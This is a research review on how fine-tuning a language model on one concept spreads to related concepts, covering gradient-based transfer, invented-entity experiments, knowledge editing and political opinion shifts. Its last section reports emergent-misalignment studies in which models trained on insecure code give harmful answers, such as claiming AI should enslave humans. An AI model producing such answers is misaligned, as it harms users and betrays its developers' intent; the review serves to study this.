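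| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

A narrow range keeps items distinct, but the system's judgements of which items are alike are then close to chance. Generalisation is best when half the space is within range, and beyond that both generalisation and identification decline. Graded similarity does better than all-or-nothing similarity. For items on a circle, Nurisso and colleagues also analyse similarity that falls in a straight line to zero at the same range. With half the circle within range, their formulas give about 0.80 for generalisation and 0.85 for identification, so a gradual decline in similarity would benefit a system that needs both abilities.

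They then trained a small network with only 10 internal dimensions on 50 items placed around a circle. When they trained it to judge which items were closest, the similarity it learned fell roughly linearly with distance until it reached zero. When they trained the same network to reproduce its inputs instead, each item's representation had only small, random-looking overlaps with the others. The gradual decline therefore came from what the training rewarded. Language models learn their representations by predicting text, and this rewards treating robins and sparrows alike in many contexts, but nothing guarantees the same for every pair of concepts that people find similar.

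Experiments on larger models partly support this trade-off. Nurisso and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on photographs of birds, varying how much the training rewarded naming the species versus judging which species were closer in evolution. As training put more weight on evolutionary closeness, the model got better at judging it and worse at identifying species. They also asked three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which of two people was born closer to a given year. Answers became less reliable as that year moved further from both birth years, and the models' effective range was about 70 to 80 years. This shows a limited range in language models, but Nurisso and colleagues say the trade-off still has to be shown in them.

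Nurisso and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models for this test, so the link to transfer is an inference. If a model cannot tell remote concepts apart, transfer should level off beyond some distance. Nurisso and colleagues compare the models' answers with a curve of this form, an exponential decline towards a constant floor.

### What training on one example does elsewhere

Gradient descent changes parameters, so its effect on other outputs depends on the parameters they share with the trained output, not on any beliefs about regions. This effect is simple to calculate if the parameters move so little that the gradients can be treated as constant, an approximation known as linearisation.

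Let g₁ be the gradient of the model's output on the training example, and suppose the output has to rise by r. The parameters move along g₁ by some multiple a. This raises the training output by a times the squared length of g₁, so a must equal r divided by that squared length. For another input with gradient g, the same step changes the output by

$$\Delta f=\frac{g_1\cdot g}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\;r$$

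Take a model with two parameters, a training gradient of (1, 0) and a required correction of 1.

| Gradient of the test input | Cosine distance from the training gradient | Change in the test output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (-0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | -0.6 |
| (3, 4) | 0.4 | 3 |

In the top three rows, where all the gradients have length 1, transfer equals one minus the cosine distance. Unlike Shepard's decline, this one is a straight line and continues below zero, where training the model to say one thing more often makes it say another less often.

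The last row breaks the pattern because its gradient is long. It is less aligned with the training gradient than (0.8, 0.6) is, but the output changes by three times the correction the developer asked for. Some outputs are more sensitive to the parameters than others, and the cosine does not measure this difference.

These distances are all between gradients, whereas a developer usually has distances between texts or activations. Whether the two kinds of distance agree depends on how the model represents its inputs. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* examines a network model of human learning that has input units for single features and for pairs of features, and finds that generalization falls approximately exponentially with distance. Counting the active units shows why. An item with four features activates four single units and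 six pair units, ten in all. If the output is a weighted sum of the active units, its gradient with respect to the weights is one for each active unit, and the formula above reduces to the share of units that two items have in common.

| Features in common with the training item | Transfer with single units only (%) | Transfer with single and pair units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 |
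| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same learning rule and items, but adding units for pairs turns a straight line into a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. So a network can produce something close to Shepard's curve without averaging over regions. The shape comes from the representation the network has when training begins.

A second example of the same behaviour can spread it more widely, even when the two examples are close together. Suppose the developer adds the input with gradient (0.8, 0.6) to the training set. The first example already moved this input by 0.8. If the developer wants it to change by the full 1 as well, the parameters have to move to (1, 0.33). The input at (0, 1), which had not moved at all, then changes by 0.33, and the change in the opposing input goes from -0.6 to -0.33. The size principle would instead predict that a second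 example close to the first narrows the spread.

Suppose instead that the developer wants to protect (0.8, 0.6) and trains the model to leave its output there unchanged. The parameters then have to move to (1, -1.33), so the output at (0, 1) now changes by -1.33 and the output at the opposing input by -1.67. Protecting one neighbour has increased the unwanted change at both of these inputs. A model with only two parameters has no other way to meet both requirements, while a real model has many more. Even so, the example shows that testing a safeguard only on the inputs it was designed to protect can mislead.

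### A minimum amount of spillover

The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues extends the one-example calculation to a small training set and a whole population of test inputs. It uses tangent-space overlap, γ, the effect on the test outputs of the least influential direction in which training can move the parameters. With the outputs left at their original scale, the result is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(\Delta f(x))^2\bigr]\;\geq\;c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

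The left side is half the average squared change in the test outputs. On the right, r is the vector of errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, σ_max is the largest change in the training outputs that a parameter step of length one can cause, and c is a constant.

To remove errors of total size ‖r‖, the parameters have to move at least ‖r‖/σ_max, because a step of length one corrects at most σ_max. Nearly all of that movement lies in directions available to training, and each unit of movement in any of these directions produces a root-mean-square change of at least γ in the test outputs. Multiplying these two bounds gives the minimum. Doubling either the overlap or the correction quadruples the guaranteed spillover.

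The proof assumes a squared-error loss and few training examples compared with the number of parameters. It also assumes that no training gradient is a linear combination of the others, that the gradients change slowly as the parameters move, and that the initial errors are small enough for the parameters to end training close to where they began. Fine-tuning a language model usually involves a different loss and often thousands of examples, so the theorem does not cover it as stated.

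Another limit of the theorem is that low overlap doesn't rule out spillover, even though high overlap guarantees it. Suppose a training set makes two directions available, and the test outputs respond strongly to one and not at all to the other. The overlap is then zero, but spillover can still be large if the correction uses the direction the test outputs respond to.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, changed the desired outputs for a few inputs from one population, and fine-tuned on those. They then measured spillover, the change in outputs for the other population. In one set of experiments, each population lay close to six directions in an 80-dimensional space, and they varied how many directions the populations shared.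 With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised average spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model.

The average distance between the populations cannot account for that rise. Both centre on zero and the researchers drew from them independently, so the average squared distance between a training input and a test input is the same however many directions the populations share. The average cosine stays at zero because positive and negative values cancel. Sharing more directions does change how often two inputs are strongly aligned or opposed. This change would show up in a measure that compared individual inputs, but not in one that averaged over the populations.

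In another set of experiments, the researchers made the test population more spread out, which increased its straight-line distance from the training inputs. Spillover grew with distance instead of shrinking. In the linear model, this happens because the gradient at an input is the input itself, so doubling an input's length doubles both its gradient and the change in its output. The test inputs became longer without changing direction. This is good evidence against relying on straight-line distance, but it provides little evidence about cosine distance, and even less about whether a question on whales is further from robins than one on sparrows.

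The researchers also tested a common safeguard, a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values. The parameters moved much less, but spillover remained large wherever overlap was large. Developers who limit the size of an update to try to contain its effects should therefore also measure those effects directly.

Research on reusing pretrained models supports the same conclusion. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) study transfer in a different sense, which is how much training on one task helps a model learn another. They prove that two tasks can be arbitrarily far apart by standard measures of the distance between data distributions and still depend on the same internal features. For example, one task might be to predict a quantity and the other to predict a thousand times that quantity. The data distributions are far apart, but a model that has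 learned the first task only needs to rescale its output for the second.

Tahir and colleagues found that feature similarity predicted the benefit of transfer in a model they could solve exactly, a linear network whose features they froze after the first task. If the two tasks' target directions are at an angle θ, the error on the second task cannot fall below sin²θ, where 1 means that the features are useless. This minimum is 0.25 at 30 degrees, 0.75 at 60 and 1 at 90, so the features' usefulness declines smoothly. But whether pretraining beats training on the second task from scratch also depends on the amount of data. With their noise level and an angle of 30 degrees, the pretrained features hurt performance once the number of examples exceeds about 1.16 times the number of input dimensions. Near one example per dimension, even features at right angles to the task can help, because a model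 trained from scratch severely overfits the noise there.

### Features that overlap

A similar calculation applies to activations. Researchers often picture a concept as a direction, called a feature, in a model's activation space, and its strength as how far the activation vector extends in that direction. A model can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but the features then cannot all be at right angles to each other. If fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens any that point partly the same way.

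Suppose a feature for reckless medical advice points along (1, 0), one for contempt for the user along (0.6, 0.8), and one for caution along (-0.8, 0.6). Training that adds 1 along the first direction raises contempt by 0.6 and lowers caution by 0.8. Training on bad medical advice would then make a model's responses more contemptuous because the two features overlap, which would explain emergent misalignment without requiring the model to infer anything about its own character.

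How well semantic distance predicts transfer depends on why features overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the small network of Nurisso and colleagues, 50 items shared 10 dimensions. If their directions have equal lengths, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs must be at least 0.29. This kind of overlap need not follow meaning, and it looked like noise in the version of the network that learned only to reproduce its inputs. The minimum is much smaller in larger spaces, about 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, so crowding alone doesn't force large overlaps in a model of that size. If two features overlap substantially there, the training text is a more likely reason, perhaps because the features often occur together or lead to similar continuations. That kind of overlap should track meaning better, although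 features that occur together need not be similar.

Evidence from language models fits the idea that different training sets can push a model in the same direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* compares the parameter changes produced by fine-tuning on different narrow harmful tasks and finds high cosine similarities between them. Blending the parameters of two of these fine-tuned models produced models that were still harmful. If training on different harmful topics changes the parameters in similar ways, the distance between the topics should matter less than the fact that both are harmful. These comparisons require models that have already been fine-tuned, so they are more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

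### Where the predictions conflict

| Account | Shape of the decline | Can transfer be negative? | Effect of a second, identical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of unknown size | Steep at first, then flatter | Not in the basic version | Less transfer |
| Similarity and coverage | Gradual, with a drop at category edges | No | None |
| Exemplar models | Sum of exponential curves | No | More transfer |
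| Linearised gradient descent | Straight line in gradient cosine, if lengths are equal | Yes | None, once the model fits the first |

The shape of the decline is the hardest of these predictions to test, because it depends on the distance scale and the accounts use different scales. Only an abrupt change at a category boundary would be fairly easy to recognise, if the test concepts lie close together on both sides of the boundary.

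Negative transfer is easier to find, but many experiments could not detect it. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts before fine-tuning, that rate can fall by one percentage point at most, so strong negative transfer looks the same as no transfer. To detect it, researchers need to test a behaviour that the model shows about half the time before fine-tuning, or measure the probabilities of answers instead of counting them. Even then, negative transfer would not uniquely support the gradient account, because a Bayesian learner also shows it when the candidate groups exclude each other. For example, a learner deciding between even and odd numbers lowers its expectations for odd numbers after seeing an even one. The features account does not always predict negative transfer. The small network of Nurisso and colleagues sets negative overlaps to zero, so strengthening one item cannot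 suppress another.

The theories differ most on the effect of more data. A researcher could fine-tune one model on a few sentences about robins and another on many, stop both at the same accuracy on robins, and then test them on sparrows. Less transfer from the larger set would favour the size principle, and more would count against it. The table's entry for gradient descent holds for squared error, where an example stops changing the parameters once the model fits it. The usual loss for language models keeps falling as the training answers become more probable, so repeated sentences continue to change the parameters. Both models therefore have to stop at the same accuracy on robins.

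## New facts and opinions about related concepts

Even with careful training, testing transfer from robins to sparrows has a weakness because the model has already read about both birds, and nobody can list everything it read. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the entities and their properties, so that nothing in the earlier training text could link one entity to another. Theirs is the most tightly controlled test of whether a new fact spreads more to closely related entities than to distant ones.

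### Eight invented entities

The training text consists of sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", where bisder is an entity and chubbling bragely is a property. Each of the eight entities inherits six properties from the tree. It shares all six with its nearest relative, four with the next two entities and two with the other four. No sentence names a category, so a model can learn the tree only from which entities share which properties.

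The researchers then gave one entity an extra property, the probe, and never stated it for that entity's nearest relative, the target. Each of the six entities outside this pair also received an extra property of its own, which served as a control. The text never attributes any of these seven properties to the target. If transfer follows the tree, the model should still find the probe more probable for the target than the controls. The measure, which Sobotka and colleagues call the induction advantage, is

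$$A=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\Bigl[\log p\bigl(P\mid f(E)\bigr)-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p\bigl(C_i\mid f(E)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here E is the target, P is the probe, the C's are the controls, and F is a set of 12 sentence frames, such as "It is known that" followed by the entity. An advantage of 1 means the probe is about 2.7 times as probable as a typical control. The probe and the controls share a verb in this comparison, so the scores depend only on the adverb. All the adverbs have the same number of tokens. Ten of the 12 frames never occurred in training, so the model was probably not just completing a memorised sentence.

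The researchers resumed the original pretraining of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers publish intermediate versions, and mixed these sentences into the data. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in every batch contained invented facts, which made up about 2 to 4% of the text. This is closer to how a model learns about an obscure subject in pretraining than to typical fine-tuning, where the new examples are often all the data.

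The results followed the tree in both main test models, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. Both models gave the highest probability to facts they had been trained on, a lower one to the probe for the target, and the lowest to the controls. Each result averages three runs with newly invented words. In the comparison runs without shared properties, the training text still covered the probe and the controls, but the models no longer gave the probe a higher probability than the controls. The original order also held with much larger batches for the Pythia model, which cut the invented facts to about 0.1% of the text, but the model learned the distinction more slowly.

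This is strong evidence about order but weak evidence about the shape of the decline, because the six control entities are at different distances from the target. Suppose the target's log-probability is -4 for the probe, -6 for the controls of the two middle entities and -8 for those of the four most distant ones. The controls then average -7.33, so the advantage is 3.33. If all six controls were at -7.33, the advantage would be the same, but transfer would drop at the edge of the closest category and stay level beyond it. Since every outside entity has its own control property, averaging the middle and distant groups separately would distinguish these cases without new training.

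Sobotka and colleagues report three levels of similarity in the models' activations. The average cosine similarity between two entities rises with each additional level of the tree they share. The activations therefore have a graded structure, but this measure shows how similar the entities' activations are after training rather than how far a fact spreads between them.

### Real concepts

Four years earlier, Misra and colleagues found the same order for real animals. They fine-tuned their models to judge whether statements about properties were true, whereas language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token. The later experiment with invented entities rules out prior knowledge of the animals as an explanation and shows that ordinary next-token training is enough to produce the effect.

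The invented tree also leaves out cases where category and similarity conflict. Two entities in the same category of the tree are always more similar than two in different categories, because their similarity consists of shared properties inherited through the tree. Among real concepts, a penguin is a bird but unlike most birds, and a bat is a mammal but resembles a small bird in some ways. A model that relied only on categories would extend a fact about robins to penguins and not to bats, while one that relied only on similarity might do the reverse.

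Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra studied this question in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2025). According to Sobotka and colleagues' summary, taxonomic relations and similarity jointly explain which properties the models extend. For real concepts, one would therefore expect a gradient within a category and some drop at its edge, which is roughly what the similarity-coverage model predicts for people. However, the study tested finished models and did not follow them as they learned a new fact, so it did not measure how steep the gradient is after fine-tuning.

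### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Sobotka and colleagues found that models with more pretraining developed a larger induction advantage from the same invented facts. They started from Pythia versions between 0 and 143,000 training steps and OLMo 2 versions between 0 and 1.9 million, and the trend held with a few exceptions. General language training apparently helps a model group new entities by what they share.

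Increasing model size had the opposite effect. With the same invented data, the advantage was larger in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) than in the 2.8-billion one, and larger in the 1-billion OLMo 2 model than in the 7-billion one. The researchers suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, while a small one represents entities more economically through their categories. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and developed the advantage more slowly.

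Weaker learning of the trained facts can't explain this result, since the larger models learned them faster. But the induction advantage is the transfer to a fact's nearest relative minus the transfer to everything else, so it shrinks if the first falls or the second rises. Only the memorisation account predicts less transfer to the nearest relative, so a developer worried about spillover would want both quantities reported separately for each model size. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so learning rate may have varied along with size. The amount of data was fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more.

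Both the memorised facts and the transfer faded within a few hundred steps once the invented text stopped and pretraining continued on ordinary text. In another experiment, a model first learned one tree and then a conflicting one that regrouped the same entities. Transfer along the old tree faded, but transfer along the new one stayed weaker than in a model that had never seen the old tree. A relation axis that correctly describes the latest training data can therefore overstate transfer if the model previously learned a different grouping.

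A prompt can also change which entities count as close. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the shared properties alone, then stated the probe and control properties only in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended the probe to the nearest relative in preference to the controls. When the prompt instead listed properties that implied a different grouping, the models adopted that grouping after enough repetitions. Testing a fine-tuned model with bare questions may therefore give a different gradient from the one users encounter if their prompts introduce other categories.

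### Changing a fact the model already knows

Adding a fact about an unknown entity is simple because no existing belief has to change. Knowledge editing changes a fact that a model has already stored, often by directly adjusting a small part of its parameters. If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, tests of ripple effects check whether its other answers are consistent with the edit.

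A question one step away, such as which country the tower is in, combines the edit with one other fact. A question two steps away, such as which language people speak in that country, needs one more fact. The tests also include facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's height of about 330 metres and the Louvre's location in Paris.

These requirements don't line up with semantic distance. The Louvre is closer in meaning to the Eiffel Tower than the Italian language is, yet the answer about the Louvre should stay put and the answer about the language should change. A perfect edit would produce a jagged gradient, with transfer to some close facts and to some remote ones. If transfer did fall smoothly with distance, it would damage the Louvre and leave the language untouched. (Even closeness in content is no guarantee: a model that learns a fact in one direction often fails when asked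 for it in reverse.)

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares how five editing methods affect related facts that should change after an edit and related facts that should not. It measures how close each fact is to the edit in the layer that the method edits. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often the closer they were to the edit, as expected if transfer simply increases with closeness. For facts that should change, success was higher at moderate closeness but could be lower for very close facts whose correct new answers differed from the edit's. That would happen if the model gave the edit's new answer for those facts too. For example, a model edited to place a tower in Rome might answer "Rome" when asked which country the tower is in.

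In the same study, facts whose parameters had moved together in pretraining were more likely to update together under most of the methods. When facts that should stay the same were densely packed around an edit, the edit damaged more of them without improving the wanted changes by a comparable amount. So the damage depends on how crowded the region is as well as on the distance to any one fact. The study used naturally occurring facts and did not vary closeness or crowding in isolation, so another difference between the facts could be responsible for these patterns.

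*RippleBench* (2025) addresses the question of shape more directly, because it defines the ripple effect as a curve of expected change in the model against semantic distance, which is a generalisation gradient. The target topics come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the neighbours are Wikipedia topics, ordered by how highly a retrieval system ranks them for the target. Ranking makes it easy to get many graded distances but, like counting steps in a taxonomy, it doesn't show how large each step is. The tenth-ranked topic may be nearly a synonym of the target in a well-covered field and only loosely related in a sparse one.

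The method of changing the model matters too. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) compares editing with unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge rather than replace it. Editing favoured the changed fact at the expense of consistency elsewhere, while unlearning kept the model's wider knowledge more consistent. More data did not reliably help and could lead to updates that contradicted the model's other knowledge. A gradient measured after an edit may therefore not hold for fine-tuning on the same fact.

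### Beliefs in documents and in conversations

Developers can also implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on many invented articles that treat the belief as true, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares this method with fine-tuning on conversations in which one side states liberal or conservative views. The conversations had a weaker effect on broader questions, but still affected the model's behaviour on a task that tests for gender bias. The articles, which were about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of medical conditions, changed the model's sentiment on direct questions about these subjects. They did not change its sentiment on loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks.

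The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than implanted facts. But the preferences came in conversations and the facts in articles, so the difference could also come from format. *From Style to Facts* found that format has a large effect of its own. In its experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, new knowledge generalised much better from question-and-answer training data than from documents. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same political views into articles and the same facts about the gig economy into conversations.

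The subjects also differ in breadth. Being liberal or conservative implies positions on many issues, including gender, while an opinion about the gig economy implies much less about anything else. The gender-bias task may therefore not have been far from the training data. The labels "tangential" and "broader" don't establish that the two sets of test questions were equally distant from their training data, and a difference in distance may partly explain why the effects reached further in one case than in the other.

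### Opinions that shift together

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports numbers for a wider range of topics. Graham and colleagues made their slanted economics models by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions with answers in dry academic prose. Another copy of GPT-4.1 then scored the models' answers on other topics from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the change in score from the original model for economics questions held back from training and for seven of the ten other areas.

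| Topic | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | -0.23 | +0.26 | 0.49 |
| Criminal justice | -0.32 | +0.20 | 0.52 |
| Non-Western politics | -0.23 | +0.20 | 0.43 |
| Environment | -0.25 | +0.17 | 0.42 |
| Health and medicine | -0.17 | +0.23 | 0.40 |
| Personal relationships | -0.19 | +0.15 | 0.34 |
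| Cultural taste | -0.13 | +0.20 | 0.33 |
| Moral foundations | -0.15 | +0.16 | 0.31 |

The last column is the best guide to transfer because subtracting one model's result from the other's removes the effects that fine-tuning on economics has regardless of slant. Such effects can be large, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* found when its two opposed models gave similar answers. Here, even the model trained on balanced economics answers moved 0.11 to the right on criminal justice.

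The gap averages 0.40 across all ten areas, about four-fifths of the gap on economics. The gap on criminal justice is larger than on economics, but this may be chance, since the uncertainty on some individual shifts is around 0.1. Graham and colleagues found smaller shifts on everyday questions, such as those about food and holidays, and almost none on questions chosen to have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The gap seems to stay roughly level across political subjects and decline outside them, rather than fall steadily with distance from economics.

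Their models trained on musical taste show the same pattern. One learned to answer questions about music as a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. It moved 0.31 to the right on the environment and 0.30 on criminal justice, but only 0.20 on cultural taste and 0.07 on leisure and aesthetics. Music is surely closer in topic to leisure than to criminal justice, but the order makes sense if relatedness is measured by political content instead.

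The scoring scale may also explain that order. A judge looking for political lean will find more of it in an answer about prisons than in one about hobbies, however right-wing the speaker is, so leisure scores may have less room to move. Graham and colleagues could check this by telling the original model to answer every question as a committed conservative would, then dividing each topic's shift after fine-tuning by its shift under that instruction.

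The same difficulty affects their test without a judge, which used 1,506 opinion-poll questions from the Pew Research Center to measure whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. Between the models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning economics, the difference in this score was 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, 0.14 on economic inequality, and zero on views of government and on automation. The difference was again larger for guns than for economic inequality, the subject nearest to the training data. But if Democrats and Republicans answer a question in much the same way, no model can be much closer to one than to the other, so the score has to stay near zero.

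Showing a model slanted text doesn't always produce a plateau across political topics. When Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning economics examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them, its answers on economics moved by 0.22, nearly as much as after fine-tuning, but its answers in the other ten areas moved by only about 0.01 on average. Left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the other areas by 0.12 to 0.19. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so left-leaning examples may only bring out existing associations, while right-leaning ones have to counteract them.

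The effects are less clear in some models. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, right-leaning economics data moved opinions in other areas only 0.04 to the right. Balanced economics data moved them 0.06 to the right, so the slant of the training answers cannot explain the rightward shift. Left-leaning data did have a distinct effect, moving opinions 0.09 to the left.

Fine-tuning affects even answers to non-political questions when the trained trait can show up in any answer. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the tone of a wellness magazine, then scored how credulous its answers were. The score rose by 0.47 on new food questions, by 0.53 on architecture and design, and by 0.27 on the questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, where answers had barely changed after economics training. The edge of a plateau therefore depends on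 what the model learned, so a list of unrelated topics that works as a control for one training set can fail for another.

### Opinions in surveys

Another way to study opinions is to teach a model how answers vary across a population. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Pew survey questions about one topic at a time, so that the probability of each answer would match the share of Americans who chose it. The eight topics included religion, gender, the environment and COVID-19. Jo then compared the model's answer distributions on the other seven topics with the survey's, using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

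Training on any topic improved the match on almost every other topic. The largest improvements were from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust, and from technology companies to the culture surrounding technology. Jo takes this as evidence that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related.

Part of the near-universal improvement, however, has nothing to do with any topic. The original model's answers were too far from the human spread, and adjusting its confidence by the same factor on every question corrects some of that. In Jo's main experiment, which mixed the topics, this adjustment reduced the average distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13. More than half of the improvement could therefore be achieved without learning anything about Americans' opinions, and a model trained only on religion could carry that part over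 to technology.

Two of the three largest improvements were also on the same test topic, trust in institutions. Perhaps the original model was especially bad at those questions and had the most to gain from any training. To test relatedness, one would compare different training topics on the same test topic, such as whether training on politics helps with trust more than training on religion or gender does. It would also help to rank the topics by relatedness beforehand.

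Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined a model's neurons to explain why fine-tuning on one political topic shifts its stance on others (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*). They distinguish general political neurons, which govern a model's stance on many topics, from topic-specific neurons. If training changes both kinds, the shift would be largest on the trained topic and roughly equal across other political topics, whatever their semantic distance from it, because only the general neurons affect them. In Graham and colleagues' results, economics shifted only slightly more than the other areas, which on this account would mean that most of the change was in the general neurons.

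### Transfer between types of relation

Work on attention heads, the components through which a language model uses earlier tokens when it computes later ones, finds a similar division into shared and specific parts. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a fault in which a model copies an answer from an irrelevant earlier sentence. For example, if the prompt states that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and then asks for the capital of China, the probability of "Tokyo" rises. Zheng and Shi searched for heads that cause the fault and switched them off without changing the model's parameters, so the benefit of a repair transfers here rather than something the model learned.

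They used 19 types of relation between words, divided into four families: association (country and capital), attribute (banana and yellow), part and whole (wheel and car) and taxonomy (sparrow and bird). For each type they found the 80 most effective heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested whether switching off those heads also repaired the fault for the other types. Their score for each repair is the share of the harm that it undoes:

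$$R=\frac{M_{\text{repaired}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

M is the model's preference for the right answer over the copied one. It is measured with the irrelevant sentence present and the heads switched off, with the sentence present and the heads left on, and without the sentence. Some test types are easier to repair than others, so Zheng and Shi subtracted the average score of all repairs on a test type from each score on that type.

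| Where the heads came from | Average score relative to other repairs |
|---|---|
| A different family | -0.054 |
| Another type in the same family | +0.069 |
| The same type | +0.512 |

Semantic distance predicts this order, and nearly four-fifths of the rise comes in the last step. But that step compares a repair on the type it was designed for with a repair on a new type, so it measures the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. Among new types, belonging to the same family adds only 0.123. The families also overlap, since a window being made of glass counts as an attribute and a table being made of wood counts as a part-whole relation. This overlap probably makes the family effect look smaller than it is.

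Heads from a different family can have a negative score without making the fault worse, because subtracting the average forces the scores for each test type to sum to zero. Each of the 19 types has one repair of its own, about four from its family and about fourteen from other families, so small negative scores for most repairs must balance the large positive score for the same type.

Before that subtraction, much of the benefit was common to all the relations. A single set of 80 heads found on a mixture of types achieved an average R of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 from heads found on the test type itself. (Values above 1 mean that the repair more than reversed the harm.) Of those 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one set found on a single type. When Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads in the sets found for whole families with the next-best ones, the average R fell from 1.31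 to 0.96, so the family-specific heads still helped.

Centring the scores in the table deliberately removes this common benefit, and a study of fine-tuning that reports only relative transfer would leave it out too. Developers need relative scores to choose which concepts to test first, but to know whether remote concepts are safe, they need the amount of change on those concepts, measured against the original model.

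## Harmful training data and distance from it

In early experiments that fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful examples, semantic distance seemed to make no difference to transfer. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every response was code with a security flaw, without any comment, and the requests never mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in over 80% of new programming tasks and also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

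The researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

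Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad effect depends on the intent implied by the training data as well as the code. Activation distance cannot distinguish the secure training set from the insecure one, because both contain the same prompts.

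The effect looked independent of distance because all eight questions are far from code and the headline figure is an average over them. The experiment could not have revealed a gradient without questions at a range of distances. The harm also varied between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* scores each question separately after training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on insecure code. On a 100-point scale of harmlessness, the model's answers fell by 22 points on a question about its wish, 17 on one about making money quickly, and only 1 on one about a dinner party. Betley and colleagues also found that closeness in format mattered, since GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a code-like format.

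### Why a narrow lesson may be harder to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by giving bad advice only on medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues ask why models become harmful in general instead. They trained a model to give bad advice only on medicine by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects, measured by KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another). Adding good advice on those subjects to the training data did not have this effect.

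Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The general solution reduces training error more for a parameter change of a given size. It is also more stable, in that disturbing it increases training error less. It has a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text as well.

An invented model with two parameters shows why the first of these differences matters. One parameter makes advice on every subject more harmful, by 1 per unit. The other makes only medical advice more harmful, by 0.5 per unit. If training has to raise harm in medical answers by 1, gradient descent from zero moves the parameters to (0.8, 0.4), which raises harm on all other subjects by 0.8. The narrow solution, (0, 2), fits the medical examples equally well, but the parameters have to move more than twice as far to reach it.

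In this example, harm rises by the same 0.8 on car repair and on poetry. So in its simplest form, the account predicts that harm drops at the edge of the training topic and stays level beyond it. Harm would decline gradually only if the general direction affected some subjects more than others, which is quite possible in a real model. The example also implies that adding good advice on other subjects to the training data should keep the general parameter from changing, but Soligo and colleagues did not find this. Mixing in good examples may still work in some settings. Betley and colleagues cite work in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code.

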